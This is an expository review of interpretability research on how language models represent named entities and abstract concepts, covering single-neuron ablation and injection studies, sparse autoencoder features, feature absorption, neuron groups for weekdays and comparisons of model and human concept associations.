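Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 met the study's criteria, which required a neuron to cause a substantial loss for its own entity without making the model's output collapse. The remaining 69 entities may depend on several neurons, or the search may have selected the wrong neuron.

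### Injection

The opposite test activates an entity's neuron when the name is missing. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At that token they set the model's state in the neuron's layer to an average over many entities. This average should indicate that X is an entity without indicating which one. They then changed the activation of a single neuron to

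$$a = m + \alpha\,(v-m)$$

where $m$ is the neuron's average over entities and $v$ is its activation when the real name is present. They tried nine values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 200 for each entity and kept the best. If $m$ is 1 and $v$ is 5, $\alpha=1$ gives the normal activation of 5, while $\alpha=32$ gives 129, far more than the neuron would reach with the real name.

An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. With the real names in place, the model passed on 109 of 262 questions, and the main comparison uses only those 109:

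| State at X | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| average over entities | 1.8% |
| average, plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| average, plus the right entity's neuron | 63.3% |

Yona and colleagues point out that the last figure is optimistic because it uses the best $\alpha$ for each entity. However, if nine independent attempts each had a 1.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed only about 15% of the time, so luck in choosing $\alpha$ can't explain most of the difference. Activating several top neurons together instead of one increased the number of successful entities only from 41 to 42 out of 79.

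The scoring may overstate what the model recalls. A neuron that makes words associated with an entity more likely could put the first token of the correct answer in the top five even if the model had not recalled the answer. For example, a neuron linked to the word "Japan" might raise the probability of "Tokyo" after almost any question about a city. Yona and colleagues mention this risk and note that their questions cover few relations.

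### People, places and film titles

The 200 entities come from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata. Yona and colleagues started with countries, cities and famous people, and filled the remaining places with the most popular entities that had at least two questions. They list the results in four groups:

| Group | Entities | Passed ablation | Share | Examples that passed | Examples that failed |
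|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 26 | 54% | Barack Obama, Edgar Allan Poe | Mark Twain, Muhammad Ali |
| Locations | 82 | 56 | 68% | Paris, Peru | Berlin, Italy |
| Organisations | 6 | 4 | 67% | European Union, Oasis | Nine Inch Nails, The Band |
| Other | 64 | 45 | 70% | Star Wars, Breaking Bad | The Matrix, Doctor Who |

People passed least often, but with 48 of them the gap could be chance. Six organisations are too few for any comparison.

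The "other" group consists mostly of titles, including films such as *Toy Story*, television series such as *Friends*, the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the songs "Let It Be" and "Happy Birthday to You". Most of these would be works of art in OntoNotes and miscellaneous in CoNLL-2003. The pass rate suggests that single neurons for individual entities are about as common for titles as for places. Each title has its own neuron and the researchers chose the grouping, so this does not mean that the model has a neuron for films.

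Some entries in this group are harder to categorise. "Jesus in Islam" is the title of an encyclopedia article about one religion's view of a person. "19" could be a number or Adele's first album. Babylon and Budapest look like cities, but "Babylon" is also the title of a film and "Budapest" the title of a song.

The other groups also contain some odd entries. Apollo, Ganesha and Krishna are listed as people, although Few-NERD has a separate class for gods. The White House is listed as an organisation, which fits when the name refers to the administration but not when it refers to the building. Moving a few entries would change the percentages slightly but not which neurons passed.

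All 200 entities are well known, and Yona and colleagues report that the method works better for more popular ones. English Wikipedia alone has about seven million articles, many times the number of neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, so even if single neurons for individual entities exist, most entities cannot have one.

### Neurons that two entities share

In three pairs of entities, both entities have the same top neuron. The two names in each of these pairs end in the same word, and the researchers read the activations at that word. The names in a fourth pair also end in the same word, but the two entities have different top neurons.

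| Pair | Same neuron? | Groups | Passed ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | yes | location, organisation | both |
| Troy, Helen of Troy | yes | location, person | Troy only |
| Japan, Empire of Japan | yes | both locations | both |
| Mexico, New Mexico | no | both locations | New Mexico only |

The neuron shared by Japan and the Empire of Japan is the easiest to explain, because the empire was an earlier form of the same state. Atlético de Madrid is a football club, so a named-entity scheme would put it in a different class from the city of Madrid. The neuron they share can't be specific to either. It may respond to the word "Madrid", or to anything connected with the city.

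The same neuron ranks first for both Troy and Helen. Suppressing it impairs recall about the city, but the neuron does not pass the test for Helen. It may represent Troy wherever the name occurs, while the information that identifies Helen comes from the word "Helen". The stability score would still select it for her because the prompts about her also end in "Troy".

The last word of a name doesn't always determine the result. The neuron for New Mexico is in layer 4 and the one for Mexico is in layer 1, so the model may need a few more layers to combine "New" with "Mexico". The neurons for "Let It Be" and "Happy Birthday to You" are in layer 5, and both passed. These neurons probably respond to the whole title, because a neuron for the word "be" or "you" would carry almost no information about either song.

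"Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam", however, are entries for the same person but have different neurons, both in layer 1. The neuron for "Jesus in Islam" might respond mainly to the word "Islam", or the model may treat the two as separate topics, since text about one differs a good deal from text about the other.

### Titles made of ordinary words

The same doubt applies to titles that are everyday words. *Up*, *Cars*, *Rent* and *Frozen* have neurons that passed the ablation test, but *Drive* and *Saw* do not. Of the 16 titles made up of "The" and one ordinary word, such as *The Fly* and *The Village*, 13 passed.

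Neither intervention can distinguish a neuron for the film *The Fly* from one that responds to the word "fly" in any context. Reversing the word neuron would disrupt the model's processing of "Who directed The Fly?", and recall would drop. Questions about Donald Trump would be unaffected because they don't contain the word. Activating the neuron at X would in effect put the word back into the question, and the model might then recognise the title.

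Yona and colleagues repeated their neuron search for three entities, changing how the prompts referred to each one. Most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, although "FBI" and "Investigation" have nothing in common as words. "Paris" led to the same neuron in several languages.

For the FBI and Paris, these results rule out a neuron that responds only to one string of letters. The evidence for Obama is weaker because many variants of his name end in "Obama". Testing whether the neuron also responds to Michelle Obama would be useful.

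The three entities also have distinctive names, so the results do not apply to *Up*. A neuron for the ordinary word "up" might also respond to its translations, and would then pass a multilingual test. These titles need a test that keeps the word the same and changes its meaning. A researcher could compare the neuron's activation in "The director of Up", "The price went up" and an ordinary sentence that starts with a capitalised "Up". Until someone does this, the neurons for one-word titles are only weak evidence that models have neurons for individual films.

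### Other models

Further training to follow instructions changed the neurons little. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its neurons pass the ablation test. This shows that the neurons remain after the extra training, but because the two models share most of their training, it doesn't show that a separately trained model would develop them.

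In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same company, the top neurons are again mostly in early layers, but the interventions work less well. Only 42 entities both pass the ablation test and have questions that the model can answer. The comparison of Obama with Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues added a cleaner one of London with Paris. This second comparison is less convincing because they chose it after seeing the data.

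Results in other families are even weaker. In the table, injection succeeds for an entity if activating its neurons restores at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and clearly outperforms both no injection and activating another entity's neurons. The last column shows how often a changed form of the name leads to exactly the same neuron.

| Model | Passed ablation, of 200 | Passed injection | Same neuron for other forms of the name |
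|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 of 131 | – |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 of 37 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 of 40 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 of 40 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 of 33 | 30% |

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, only five entities each pass both tests. OLMo-7B does better on injection, but suppressing its candidate neuron for one entity also harmed recall about the control, so the neuron isn't specific to that entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain why Qwen2.5-7B stands out. The other models may also spread an entity over several neurons, in which case ranking single neurons would miss much of what these models encode.

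### Grandmother cells

The title *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* alludes to a long dispute in neuroscience. In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that one or a few "gnostic neurons" determine whether someone thinks of their boss, wife or grandmother, according to Scientific American's *One Person, One Neuron?* Two years later, Jerome Lettvin mocked such ideas in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He told a story, retold in Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), about a surgeon who deletes the brain cell that codes for a patient's mother, which erases all memory of her, and then begins to look for grandmother cells.

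Recordings from human patients later made the idea more respectable. Science News' *Personable Brain Cells* describes a study in which 132 neurons responded strongly to at least one image, and 51 of them responded only to a particular person, building, animal or food. One responded only to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to a picture of a temple that the volunteer mistook for the opera house. This neuron seems to have responded to what the volunteer believed the picture showed. The language model neurons tested with forms of "FBI" and "Paris" also respond to different forms of one entity, but none of those tests involves a mistaken identity.

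The strictest form of the hypothesis is that only one neuron responds to each concept. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* treats this as an extreme position, because finding a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston in a small sample of the brain suggests that there are more. That argument doesn't apply to a language model, where researchers can search every neuron. But Yona and colleagues tested the top-ranked neuron alone or with the next few, and never the second-ranked one alone, so an entity could have several neurons that each work on their own.

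A rival view, sparse coding, holds that a small group of neurons represents each concept and that each neuron can help represent several. The Davidson Institute, a science-education centre in Israel, explains that on this view a neuron may respond selectively to Jennifer Aniston without responding only to her. The neuron that Madrid shares with Atlético fits this view better than it fits the idea of a grandmother cell.

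The published results do not show whether each of the other neurons is specific to one entity, because they cover its responses to its own entity and to generic text, but not to the other 199 names. Measuring all 197 neurons on all 200 names would show which ones also respond to related people, neighbouring cities or other films.

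## Entity categories in sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders can find categories that a model spreads over several neurons. Researchers have used them to find many features, including ones for a particular bridge and for names the model doesn't recognise. It is less clear whether these features represent the model's categories more accurately than neurons do, partly because training can produce a feature that fails to activate on some members of its category.

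### How an SAE separates categories

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the model's activations into a longer list of feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original from that list. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, describe a common version:

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(\mathbf{x}W_{\text{enc}}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{a}W_{\text{dec}}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

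JumpReLU keeps a value that is above the feature's threshold $\theta$ and turns anything lower into zero. Like a neuron, each feature has a detecting vector (in the encoder) and a writing vector (in the decoder). Training adjusts both to minimise

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_0$$

The squared distance measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the input. The other term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature.

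In an invented example, a layer with only two neurons represents cities as the direction (0.8, 0.6), closing brackets as (0.8, −0.6) and film titles as (−0.8, 0.6). An SAE has one feature for each direction and a threshold of 2.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | City feature | Bracket feature | Film feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| city name | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| closing bracket | 4 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
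| film title | −4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At a city name, the city feature's activation is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. The bracket and film features get 1.4 and −1.4, both below the threshold. The decoder multiplies the city direction by 5 and recovers (4, 3) exactly. Neuron 1 is equally active on cities and brackets, and neuron 2 on cities and films, but each feature responds to only one category.

The penalty explains why training would find these directions. A dictionary that copied the neurons, with extra features for their negative values, would also reconstruct all three inputs perfectly, but it would need two active features for each input, which doubles the penalty. However, the loss has no term for categories. It is lower when reconstructions use fewer features, and those features need not match the categories people use.

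### Features for a bridge, a science and flattery

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three SAEs, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on hidden states from the middle of the model, according to ckodser's summary, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. The features are therefore directions in the hidden state, not neurons.

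*Scaling Monosemanticity* examines by hand a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, an individual entity that ACE and OntoNotes would class as a facility, and another for brain sciences, a field of study, which has no class in any of the five annotation schemes. Features for more abstract ideas include several related to sycophancy. Willison, in a blog post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes the paper's examples: a "yeah, me too" kind of empathy, sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise. A researcher could not find these features using a list of names, because an annotator would have to judge the tone of a passage to label them.

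The examples show that such features exist but not how common they are. As ckodser points out, the paper doesn't explain how the bridge and brain science features were found.

The training loss also gives a reason to expect better coverage of things that appear often in text, because a feature lowers the loss only on tokens where it is active. If the reduction is the same for each mention, a feature for a bridge mentioned 1,000 times lowers the total loss 1,000 times as much as a feature for a bridge mentioned once. Even 34 million features have to cover grammar, spelling and topics as well as names, so the model may still represent a small town that has no feature.

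A feature on Neuronpedia seems to cross several entity classes. In one automatic description, it responds to types of entities such as species, objects, professions and locations. Another includes types of animals and community-related entities. The feature is active on about one token in 400. Neuronpedia shows no text that activates it, but lists the tokens it makes more likely, with "etc" at the top and others including "assorted", "whatever" and "alike".

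These words suggest lists. Writers put "etc" after a few examples, and "alike" after a pair such as "plumbers and electricians". The feature may therefore respond to a series of varied things. Species and professions would then appear in its description only because people often list them. Comparing the feature's activation at "plumbers" in a list with its activation at "plumber" in "Her father was a plumber" would test this. If only the list activates it, the feature doesn't encode a category of entity.

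### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that depend on whether the model knows anything about an entity. They asked two Gemma 2 models about attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that the labels are imperfect, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or know an entity but not the attributes tested.

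They then recorded SAE features at the last token of each name. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of the models. For each feature $j$, they computed the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown ones:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

The score for unknown entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. To find a feature that works for all four types, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the types was highest. For example, they would choose a feature that scored 0.6 on all four types over one that scored 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.2 on songs. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

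The table shows names from their examples, with the class that OntoNotes would give to both names in a row.

| Activates the known-entity feature | Activates the unknown-entity feature | OntoNotes class |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan | person |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown | person |
| San Francisco | Anthon | GPE |
| 12 Angry Men | 20 Angry Men | work of art |
| Yellow Submarine | Turquoise Submarine | work of art |

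No named-entity scheme divides entities into known and unknown. The known-entity feature groups LeBron James with San Francisco and separates *12 Angry Men* from a title that differs by one number. The division also depends on the model, since a new song is unknown to a model that finished training before its release. Ferrando and colleagues used this to check the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

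Some of the pairs could also reflect how unusual the words are. "Joordan" is a misspelling, and "Turquoise Submarine" is a rare phrase. "Wilson Brown" is better evidence, because both parts are ordinary names.

The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, starting around layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B. Features in earlier layers separated them less well and were more specific to one type of entity. The method selects features that work across entity types, so it would miss one that worked well only for unfamiliar songs.

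### Steering refusal and hallucination

To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's writing vector $\mathbf{d}$ to the hidden state:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

The researchers tested how these features affect refusals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, although the SAEs were trained on the base model. Without any intervention, the chat model refused some of 100 questions about unknown entities, typically on the grounds that it lacked the information. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model refused nearly all of them, whatever the type of entity. Strengthening the known-entity feature made refusals slightly less common, and in one case the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse a question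 about a famous player.

These are strong interventions, since the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state itself. A second test avoids this problem by removing the unknown-entity direction. If $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1, subtracting each weight vector's component along $\mathbf{d}$ stops the model from writing anything in that direction:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W\mathbf{d}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{d}$$

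For example, if $\mathbf{d}$ = (1, 0), a weight vector of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Refusals fell sharply after this change, which is better evidence that the chat model normally uses the direction when it declines to answer. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The researchers also traced how the unknown-entity feature affects recall. They copied activations from questions about known entities into questions about unknown ones and measured how far the prediction recovered. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads extract attributes from there and move them to the end of the question, where the model predicts the answer. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduces how much these later heads attend to the name, so less information about the entity reaches the end of the question.

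### Comparing features with other units

None of these examples shows that SAE features are more specific than neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on five datasets, including the entity classes of Few-NERD. However, it uses "neuron" to mean one dimension of the hidden state rather than a unit of an MLP layer.

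They measured how much a unit's activations differ between classes. If $P_i$ is the distribution of its activations on class $i$, $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy in bits, the unit's score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(P_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, suppose the two classes are people and places, and a unit is high on 75% of people and 25% of places and low on the rest. The average distribution has an entropy of 1 bit and each class's distribution has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the score is about 0.43.

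On the entity data, the dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's hidden state had an average score of 0.308, compared with 0.581 for the features of an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.621 for one with about 65,000. But Fereidouni and colleagues gave a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all came from a single class. A feature that was active on only one word in the dataset, such as "Reno", would get a perfect score even if it responded to town names in general. SAE features are inactive most of the time, so this rule probably favours them over hidden-state dimensions.

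Part of the gain appears real, because SAEs also did well when the researchers tried to remove one class without affecting the others. Their method reduces an activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target class. For instance, an activation of 6 with an 80% chance of coming from a person drops to 1.2. Across the five datasets, this worked better on SAE features than on hidden-state dimensions in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the most active units to zero worked better on SAE features in only 19 of 40. SAE features thus had an advantage mainly when the method took account of how active they were.

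Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a more practical test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to answer 113 yes-or-no questions, using either selected SAE features or the whole hidden state. Several questions concern entities, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether a historical figure was a politician. For each question, they chose the probe that did best on validation data and tested it on new data.

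SAE probes were selected for only 14 of the 113 questions, and including them slightly lowered average performance. They did not consistently improve performance when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other, and they did no better than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong. They also tended to do worse when the test examples differed from the training ones, for example when cartoon characters replaced historical figures.

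The competing probes used every number in the hidden state, so this result shows that SAE features add little to the information a probe can already use, not that neurons are better than features. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Chaudhary and Geiger, who found in 2024 that SAE features separated geographic facts less well than neurons did.

It can also be hard to match a category, such as politicians, with one feature. A probe for the phrase "living room" generalised better when the researchers reduced it from eight features to the most relevant one, but they concluded that the politician probe needed all eight. The SAE may have several features that each cover part of the politician category, rather than one that covers all of it.

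### A city feature that misses Las Vegas

In feature splitting, one feature in a small SAE corresponds to several in a larger one. A feature for cities might split into one for American cities and another for European ones. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects this with k-sparse probes, which use only k SAE features. A jump in F1 when k increases by one is a sign of splitting. If a test set contains equal numbers of American and European cities, a city probe that uses only the American feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Adding the European feature raises F1 to 1.

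The paper's test categories are the first letters of words, so the correct label is never in doubt. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, the probe for words beginning with L improved markedly with two features instead of one, but the probe for N hardly changed. Splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer active features.

Absorption causes a different problem, in which a general feature stays inactive on one of its own members because a more specific feature has taken over its work. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that the hidden state at "Reno" is (3, 0), where the first number means "city", and that at "Las Vegas" it is (3, 4), where the second number identifies that city. An SAE can reconstruct Las Vegas in two ways:

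| Features active at "Las Vegas" | Reconstruction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| city, 3 × (1, 0); Las Vegas, 4 × (0, 1) | (3, 4) | 2λ |
| Las Vegas only, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | λ |

Both reconstructions are exact, but using one feature halves the sparsity penalty. This requires the city feature to be active for Reno and inactive for Las Vegas. A detecting vector of (1, −0.75) meets this requirement because its dot product is 3 with Reno and 0 with Las Vegas.

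The description "cities" would then fit the feature almost everywhere, with an exception that readers would not expect. Yet the model represents both cities the same way, with a 3 in the city position of each hidden state. The SAE introduces this gap, whereas the GPT-2 XL neuron's response to Wednesday but not Thursday is a property of the model.

*A is for Absorption* reports more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. Researchers who want features for rarer entities need large dictionaries, so they encounter absorption more often. A researcher could fix the city category by adding the Las Vegas feature to a probe, but only if they knew that Las Vegas was missing.

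### Hierarchies of features

If a model has one feature for cities in general and others for individual cities, they should form a hierarchy in which the general feature is active whenever a feature for an individual city is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with six kinds of SAE in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*. They used images rather than text, so their results tell us more about SAE training than about how language models sort entities.

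They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was. This gives some protection against absorption, because a general feature that doesn't activate on a member of its category isn't linked to that member's feature. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. In a standard SAE on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, 80 of the 2,120 features in the hierarchy were at the third level or deeper. In another SAE design, trained to reconstruct each input at several levels of sparsity, 1,147 of 3,341 were.

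Even when both features were active, their strengths often did not match. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption and illustrate it with tennis and tennis rackets. Suppose the racket feature has activations of 2, 4 and 6 on three images, and the tennis feature has 5, 4 and 2. The tennis feature weakens as the evidence for a racket gets stronger, but it is active on all three images, so a test for ordinary absorption would not detect the problem. A researcher who looked only at the tennis feature's strongest activations would find few rackets and might describe the feature too narrowly.

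Some groups were not ones a person would choose. A bird feature had chickens below it, and roosters, hens and eggs below those, but it also included angels, probably because of their wings. Another group combined swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which look quite different but share the word "pool". CLIP had learned from captions, so a shared word could bring them together. In a language model, which learns from words alone, a group based on a shared word would be easy to mistake for a category of entities.

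### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Features can also be built directly from a model's neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, recorded the activations of all the neurons in an MLP layer on many tokens. They arranged these in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product:

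$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ gives the weights of the neurons in one group, and $Y$ gives the strength of each group at each token. The method keeps only the largest weights in a group and sets the rest to zero. Suppose three neurons have activations of (4, 3, 0) at "Monday" and (4, 0, 3) at "Tuesday". With one group for each day, the first neuron belongs to both groups, the second only to Monday's and the third only to Tuesday's.

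Shafran and colleagues found that the groups of neurons for the seven days of the week shared a core, and that each day also had some neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other five days. When the researchers factored the groups again, allowing fewer groups each time, single days merged into parts of the week and then into a general group for days. Allowing fewer groups forces some merging, but it doesn't guarantee that the merged groups will make sense, as these did.

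To test the neurons' effects, they gave GPT-2 Large the words "I think that" and amplified either the core or the neurons specific to one day. The table shows how this changed the model's score for each day as the next word.

| Neurons amplified | Change for the day itself | Change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's own | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday's own | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
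| Thursday's own | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Saturday's own | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |

Amplifying the shared core raised all seven days, by 4.7 to 6.0. The category "day of the week" and the specific day thus seem to depend on different neurons in the same layer. Tuesday's own neurons work mainly by making the other days less likely, so a search for neurons that promote "Tuesday" could easily miss them.

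This is stronger evidence about neurons than an SAE feature provides, because the groups consist of the model's own parts. But it covers only the seven names of days, which OntoNotes classes as dates. The test measured no other words, so the core might also raise "January" and serve a broader category of time. The study did not look for a shared core among cities or films, which are categories with far more members.

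In more general tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the neuron groups detected concepts about as well as published SAEs and were better at steering the model's text towards a concept. These tests used at most 400 groups per layer, compared with the many thousands of features in a published SAE, so the method has not yet been shown to find rare entities.

### Splitting a unit without changing the model

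An SAE's reconstruction is approximate, so putting it back into the model changes the model's predictions. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *DUNE* by splitting a unit into parts that always add up to the original. They developed the method mainly for image models but also tried it on two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. In the language models, each unit is one number in an MLP layer's output, computed as a weighted sum of the layer's neuron activations, so the method groups neurons by when they contribute to that number.

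The method starts from the tokens on which the unit is most active and computes how much each neuron contributed at each token. A clustering algorithm groups tokens with similar contributions, and each cluster becomes a subunit. If a neuron contributes mainly in one cluster, that cluster's subunit gets all of the neuron's weight. If no cluster or set of clusters stands out, all the subunits share the weight equally.

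In this made-up example, a unit gives its three neurons weights of 2, 3 and 1:

| | Neuron activations | Unit | Subunit 1, weights (2, 0, 0.5) | Subunit 2, weights (0, 3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| city name | (3, 0, 1) | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| closing bracket | (0, 2, 1) | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

The unit's activation is 7 for both a city and a bracket, but the subunits' activations differ between the two. They still sum to 7, so the rest of the model receives the same input as before.

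DUNE's reconstruction was exact in both language models, but its subunits were not always easier to interpret than SAE features. In one layer of Gemma, the subunits did best on a test of how well a unit's description predicts its activation. Some SAEs did better on other tests, including one in which a language model must pick out a passage that doesn't belong with four others. The ranking also changed with the threshold for counting a unit as active, because DUNE's subunits are weakly active on a lot of text.

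Three of the Gemma units split into 19 to 24 subunits each. One responded to both web-page styling and conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. Their subunits had narrower descriptions, such as music releases, sports scores and cell biology. These sound more like topics than kinds of entity. A subunit for music releases might respond to song titles, or to any text with track listings and release dates. Bağcı and colleagues note that subunits of different units may encode the same concept, because the method splits each unit separately. Counting the subunits for music would therefore overstate how many music categories the model has.

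## Abstract concepts

Researchers call concepts such as "justice" and "theory" abstract because, unlike "cat" or "table", they don't refer to a single thing that a person could perceive. *The Fluidity of Concept Representations in Human Brain Signals* (2020) draws the same contrast between "democracy" and "banana". The boundary is gradual, however. According to *Language with Vision* (2022), words are more abstract the more separate they are from physical entities and the more closely they are linked to mental states.

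Named-entity schemes mostly label names, so they include words for abstract concepts, such as "justice" and "theory", only when they are part of a name. For example, "the Department of Justice" is an organisation, and *The Big Bang Theory* would be a work of art in OntoNotes. A researcher using these labels could mistake a neuron that encodes justice for one that encodes organisations.

### What comes to mind for an abstract word

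Cognitive scientists study abstract concepts by asking people what a word brings to mind. The answers often include sights, feelings and social situations, which suggests that people connect the word to experience. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou gave the same task to 21 language models.

In the first experiment, the models listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, translated from a German study. The instructions used "sympathy" as an example, with one property from each of the study's four categories: "hug" (sensorimotor), "friends" (social), "joy" (internal state and emotion) and "sun" (verbal association). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sorted the models' answers into these categories. Its choices matched a human expert's for 67% of the answers, compared with 77% agreement between two human coders in the original study. But sorting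 three models' answers by hand changed their average result by only about 0.01.

For each category, the researchers correlated the models' answers with people's across all the words. This invented example shows the share of properties that concern emotion:

| | Grief | Adventure | Theory | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Model A | 30% | 15% | 0% | 1 |
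| Model B | 0% | 30% | 60% | −1 |

Model A's output mentions emotions for the same words as people do, but half as often. The overall rate in Model B's output matches people's, but the emotions are mentioned for the wrong words. The correlation therefore measures which words a model associates with emotion, not how often its output mentions emotion.

A second experiment used a different set of words and categories, and asked for five clues to help a partner guess the word. In a third, the models rated nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and time. The table gives the best model in each case. The human ceiling is the correlation expected between two separate panels of people.

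| Task | Best model | Correlation with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| properties of 293 abstract nouns | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| clues for 236 abstract words | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| clues for 119 concrete words | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.92 or 0.97 |
| ratings of 751 nouns | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.89 or 0.78 |

In the first experiment, the models gave too many verbal associations and too few properties about emotions and other internal states. Their answers were also more similar to one another's than to people's. Larger models did no better. Gemma 3 27B scored lowest, at 0.20, while the 4B version scored 0.27.

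Chlapanis and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. The gap is smaller for concrete words but still large, with the best model reaching only 0.53 against a ceiling above 0.9.

The models did much better when they rated words on a named dimension. How close they came to people is unclear, because the paper gives a ceiling of about 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in its appendix. The appendix describes 0.78 as the average of 14 ceilings between 0.62 and 0.91, which makes 0.89 look too high. If 0.78 is right, the best model rates words almost as well as people do. That would mean it can recognise that a word relates to emotion when asked, even though its own lists don't reflect this as people's do.

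### SAE features that track human ratings

These experiments measured only what the models wrote. To study the models' internal representations, Chlapanis and colleagues searched for SAE features in Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They started with 426 nouns: 110 for things people sense or do with their bodies, 102 for internal states, 102 for social matters and 112 abstract nouns for comparison.

For each noun, Gemini wrote ten sentences that ended with it. The researchers then removed the noun and recorded the features at the last remaining token. One sentence for "surprise" describes friends who jump out of the dark on someone's birthday and, without the noun, ends with "they have planned a". The features at "a" may therefore reflect the word the model is about to predict. A feature became a candidate for a category if its median activation over the ten sentences was above zero for at least five of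 the category's nouns.

This step could also select features that respond to a sentence's topic, because the researchers had told Gemini to match most of the sentences to the noun's category. They therefore tested the candidates with different prompts, in which they asked the model to list a word's properties, and measured how closely each feature's activation followed human ratings of the 751 nouns.

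For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the human ratings. Choosing the best of many candidates inflates these correlations, but with 751 words most chance correlations would be below 0.1, so the selection can't explain a result of 0.6. Features for space, quantity and time had lower correlations.

The next table lists the best features available on Neuronpedia, which covers only some of the layers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the descriptions, which are shortened here.

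| Dimension | Correlation with people | Description |
|---|---|---|
| sensory | 0.575 | edible foods |
| movement | 0.426 | forceful or momentous events |
| internal state | 0.647 | emotional and motivational states |
| social | 0.375 | family relations |
| time | 0.373 | advantages and setbacks |

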